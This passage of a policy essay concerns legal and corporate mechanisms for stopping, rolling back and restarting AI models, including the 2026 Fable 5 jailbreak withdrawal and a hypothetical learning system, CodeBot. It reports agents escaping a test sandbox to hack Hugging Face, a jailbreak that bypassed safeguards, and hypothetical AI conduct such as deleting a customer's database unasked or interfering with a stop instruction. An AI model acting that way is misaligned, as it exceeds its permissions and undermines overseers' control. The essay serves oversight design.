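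A company that receives an order must also preserve "the model weights and telemetry" (operating records), but it may already have deleted the weights that matter. Suppose a fault enters CodeBot on 1 June, and the company becomes aware of an incident on 10 June, reports it on 25 June, the last day allowed, and receives an order on 5 July. If it deletes checkpoints after 30 days, it will have lawfully deleted the 1 June checkpoint a few days before the order. The duty to preserve should start when the company learns of the incident. It should cover the last version from before the fault, the version in use during the incident and the current version, along with their memory and the record of what each learned from. Keeping three or four extra checkpoints would add very little to the storage bill.

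### The events of June and July 2026

Neither of the summer's two emergencies clearly meets the Act's definition. Both involved models that were not learning from users, so they test the definition's wording but don't show how well it fits systems that keep learning after deployment.

In June, the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses. The model had not resisted a shutdown or, as far as anyone has said, hidden anything from a monitor. A person had used prompts to get past its restrictions, which is misuse rather than a model pursuing its own goal. On the public facts, the Secretary could not have used the Act to order the withdrawal. Lieu's office presents the bill as an improvement on that episode, but nothing in it limits export controls, so officials could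 still use them to force such a withdrawal.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This looks much more like a loss of control, but the Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills in an environment called ExploitGym when they escaped from a supposedly sealed sandbox, according to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). The Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and officials could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the Act doesn't define. The agents' goal is also open to dispute, because OpenAI intended them to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

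The exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a law that counted each case as an incident would discourage testing. SB 53's exclusion for deception is better because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. A similar clause in the AI Kill Switch Act could exclude behaviour that stays inside the test and include anything that reaches a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to take part.

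California's recommended shutdown power would leave more to officials' judgement, since it would apply to systems they "deem dangerous", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). It could have covered both events, and officials could use it to stop a faulty system before it did any harm. It would also need more protection against misuse, as the criticism of the June order shows.

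### What lawyers objected to in the June order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought this legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that using a model over the internet is an export, since the weights never leave Anthropic's machines. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

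Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises the same doubt. The law firm cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the department's website, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreign person worldwide, which the firm calls unprecedented. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the letter.

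Other critics were more concerned with procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and urges it to explain what the threat was, what would end it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, warns that shutting down a released model without a binding framework suggests the United States will decide access case by case, perhaps according to which companies officials like. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who gets to shut down a model "and based on what evidence".

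The evidence was disputed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. It also said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

The two sides differed mainly about *L* in the decision rule, the harm that a stop would prevent. This may be much less than the harm the model could do. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, withdrawing this one prevents very little. Suppose a needless withdrawal costs $120 million. An official who thinks a justified one would prevent $10 billion of harm should act at a probability of about 1%. One who thinks it would prevent $170 million should wait for 71%, and one who puts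 the figure below $120 million should not act at all. Comparing what attackers could do with and without Fable 5 might have settled the disagreement, but more proof that the jailbreak worked would not have.

For the same reason, the discovery of a jailbreak is a poor trigger by itself. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching. Anthropic called the order "disproportionate" and, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports, warned that the same approach could stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is right, and a trigger that every model meets also lets officials choose which company to punish.

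Officials may have had a reason for haste. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats an official's account that the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A company that thinks the danger is small will refuse such a request, so someone outside the company needs the power to overrule a wrong refusal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted this two days before the order, when he proposed that the government should be able to block a model after a third party had assessed it as too risky, with protection against political favouritism. But the assessment would take time, and an official facing an attack in progress might have to act first and get the assessment afterwards. One option is an order that lapses unless an assessor confirms it within a few days.

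### Automatic triggers and human judgement

Inside a company, software can trigger a stop faster than any official or manager, and it isn't under pressure to meet sales targets. An automatic stop at Knight Capital's $2 million account limit would have prevented nearly all of the firm's loss.

Software can act only on what it measures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents before automated monitors detected them, if the monitors detected them at all. The share would probably be higher for harmful learning, which doesn't produce error messages. A company that relied only on automatic triggers would have no way to act on a warning like the one from testers who thought OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o felt slightly off.

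Attackers who learn that a run of failed conversations triggers an automatic rollback can produce failures on purpose. Restoring last week's checkpoint would help them if CodeBot had since learned to resist an attack that worked on it. The company can make this harder by counting failures per customer, so that one group of accounts can't trigger a rollback.

A product team whose updates keep tripping an alarm may be tempted to raise the threshold or stop counting a certain kind of failure. Each change may be reasonable, but after a year of them the alarm may never sound. Someone outside the team should have to approve such changes and keep a record of them.

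False alarms wear people down even when the check that raises them is worth keeping. The safety check in the earlier example would cause about seven needless rollbacks among CodeBot's 144 updates a month. These would cost $3.6 million at $0.5 million each, while catching real faults would save about $14 million on average, so the company should keep the check. But its engineers would see 31 false alarms for every real one and go about four months between real ones. Sidhu and colleagues warn of this burden and leave open how to balance it against sensitivity. One remedy is to let software handle the frequent, cheap responses and alert people only when two checks both raise an alarm, which would happen about once every two months in this example.

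People also delay because they hope the next measurement will look better or don't want to be the one who cost the company $5 million. A useful countermeasure is a default action that takes effect unless someone cancels it. CodeBot's maker might write down rules like these.

| Condition | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One safety check flags an update | Pause learning and roll back | Software, immediately |
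| A second, independent check also flags it | Shut down until the older checkpoint passes both checks | The duty manager, or software after 30 minutes without a decision |
| CodeBot deletes a customer's database without being asked | Disable database commands | Software, immediately |
| CodeBot interferes with an instruction to stop | Cut off its machines | Any engineer on duty |
| Staff or customers report something that no check measures | Choose an action, or write down why none is needed, within two hours | The duty manager |

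The timed default in the second row makes continuing take more effort than stopping, because a manager who wants to keep CodeBot running has to give a reason and sign it. In the last row, a vague worry at least gets an answer from someone who can act on it.

### What companies have promised

Most large developers have published safety frameworks, but these mostly concern whether to release a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development. METR counted a company among the nine if it promised to stop deploying when dangerous abilities emerge before adequate safeguards are in place. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently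 reduced the risks. Such a promise is easier to keep before release, when no customer depends on the model.

The conditions are also poorly suited to continual learning. Nine of the twelve frameworks rely on capability thresholds, such as whether a model can help someone without expertise make a biological weapon. CodeBot's weakened refusals would not cross such a threshold, because the model would have gained no new ability. If CodeBot did learn something dangerous from the security researchers who use it, the company would find out only at the next evaluation, which might be months away under a framework designed around releases.

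Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with two lists, one of things it plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, says of the recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same.

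Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. O'Brien and colleagues raised the same concern in 2023. This argument is fairly persuasive against a long pause in development, but much weaker against a rollback or a two-day shutdown, which costs a company some sales without stopping it from competing. Companies could therefore promise to withdraw a faulty version without waiting for their competitors, and could publish the conditions for doing so.

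SB 53 may make large frontier developers reluctant to be specific, because it requires them to publish a framework and comply with it. The state could more easily enforce a promise to "roll back within an hour if two safety checks fail" than a promise to "take appropriate measures." Regulators could remove this advantage of vague wording by requiring every framework to include at least one measurable condition for withdrawing a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a partial precedent by asking for measurable risk tiers.

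### People, rehearsals and restarts

Someone must have the authority to act on written triggers. CodeBot's maker should name a duty manager for every hour of the week, and a deputy in case the manager can't be reached because of an attacker or a dead phone battery. The manager must be able to spend the $5 million without asking the sales department. Most justified stops will turn out to have been unnecessary, so the board should judge managers on whether they followed the rule given the information they had.

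The company also has to practise, for example by rolling a small share of traffic back to an old checkpoint each quarter and sending a test order through the channel a real one would use. The drill would show whether the old version still works with the current memory and tools, and how long the cloud providers that resell CodeBot take to cut off access. It would also let the company measure *C*, which it otherwise has to guess. If a rollback costs a tenth of what people feared, the threshold for ordering one should fall accordingly.

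*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes current proposals for leaving unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Well before an emergency, a company can spend an afternoon answering Feldgoise and colleagues' questions about who controls each switch and how to reach them. Its contact list should extend beyond its own staff to its cloud providers, the developer of any model it builds on, the responsible officials and the customers for whom a sudden stop would be dangerous. Each contact should have an agreed way to check that a call is genuine.

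An order also has to let the people fixing a model keep their access to it. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign nationals could have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from the models they needed to fix. The government's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted the company's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5.

Restart conditions are the part people most often leave until later. Washington published none in June, and CEPA, a think tank, describes the government as "suddenly lifting" the ban after weeks of uncertainty. Without agreed conditions, a company under pressure from customers may restart too early, or a nervous official may never approve a restart.

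One condition, based on the decision rule, is that the chance of the fault remaining should be below the threshold for stopping. Suppose CodeBot's engineers think there is a 20% chance that their repair failed, and that the fault, if still present, would show in 1% of relevant answers. About 155 consecutive fault-free answers in relevant tests would lower that chance to 5%. A single faulty answer would show that the repair had failed, and the count would start again after the next attempt. The calculation assumes that CodeBot behaves the same way in tests as with customers, so the company should also check CodeBot on a small share of real traffic.

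A system that keeps learning needs a further condition, because a version that passes its tests can relearn the fault within days. CodeBot should therefore return with its learning switched off. The company can turn learning back on once it has removed the data that caused the fault and added a test for the fault to every later release. Until then, customers will have an ordinary frozen model, which most of them presumably found acceptable a year or two ago.
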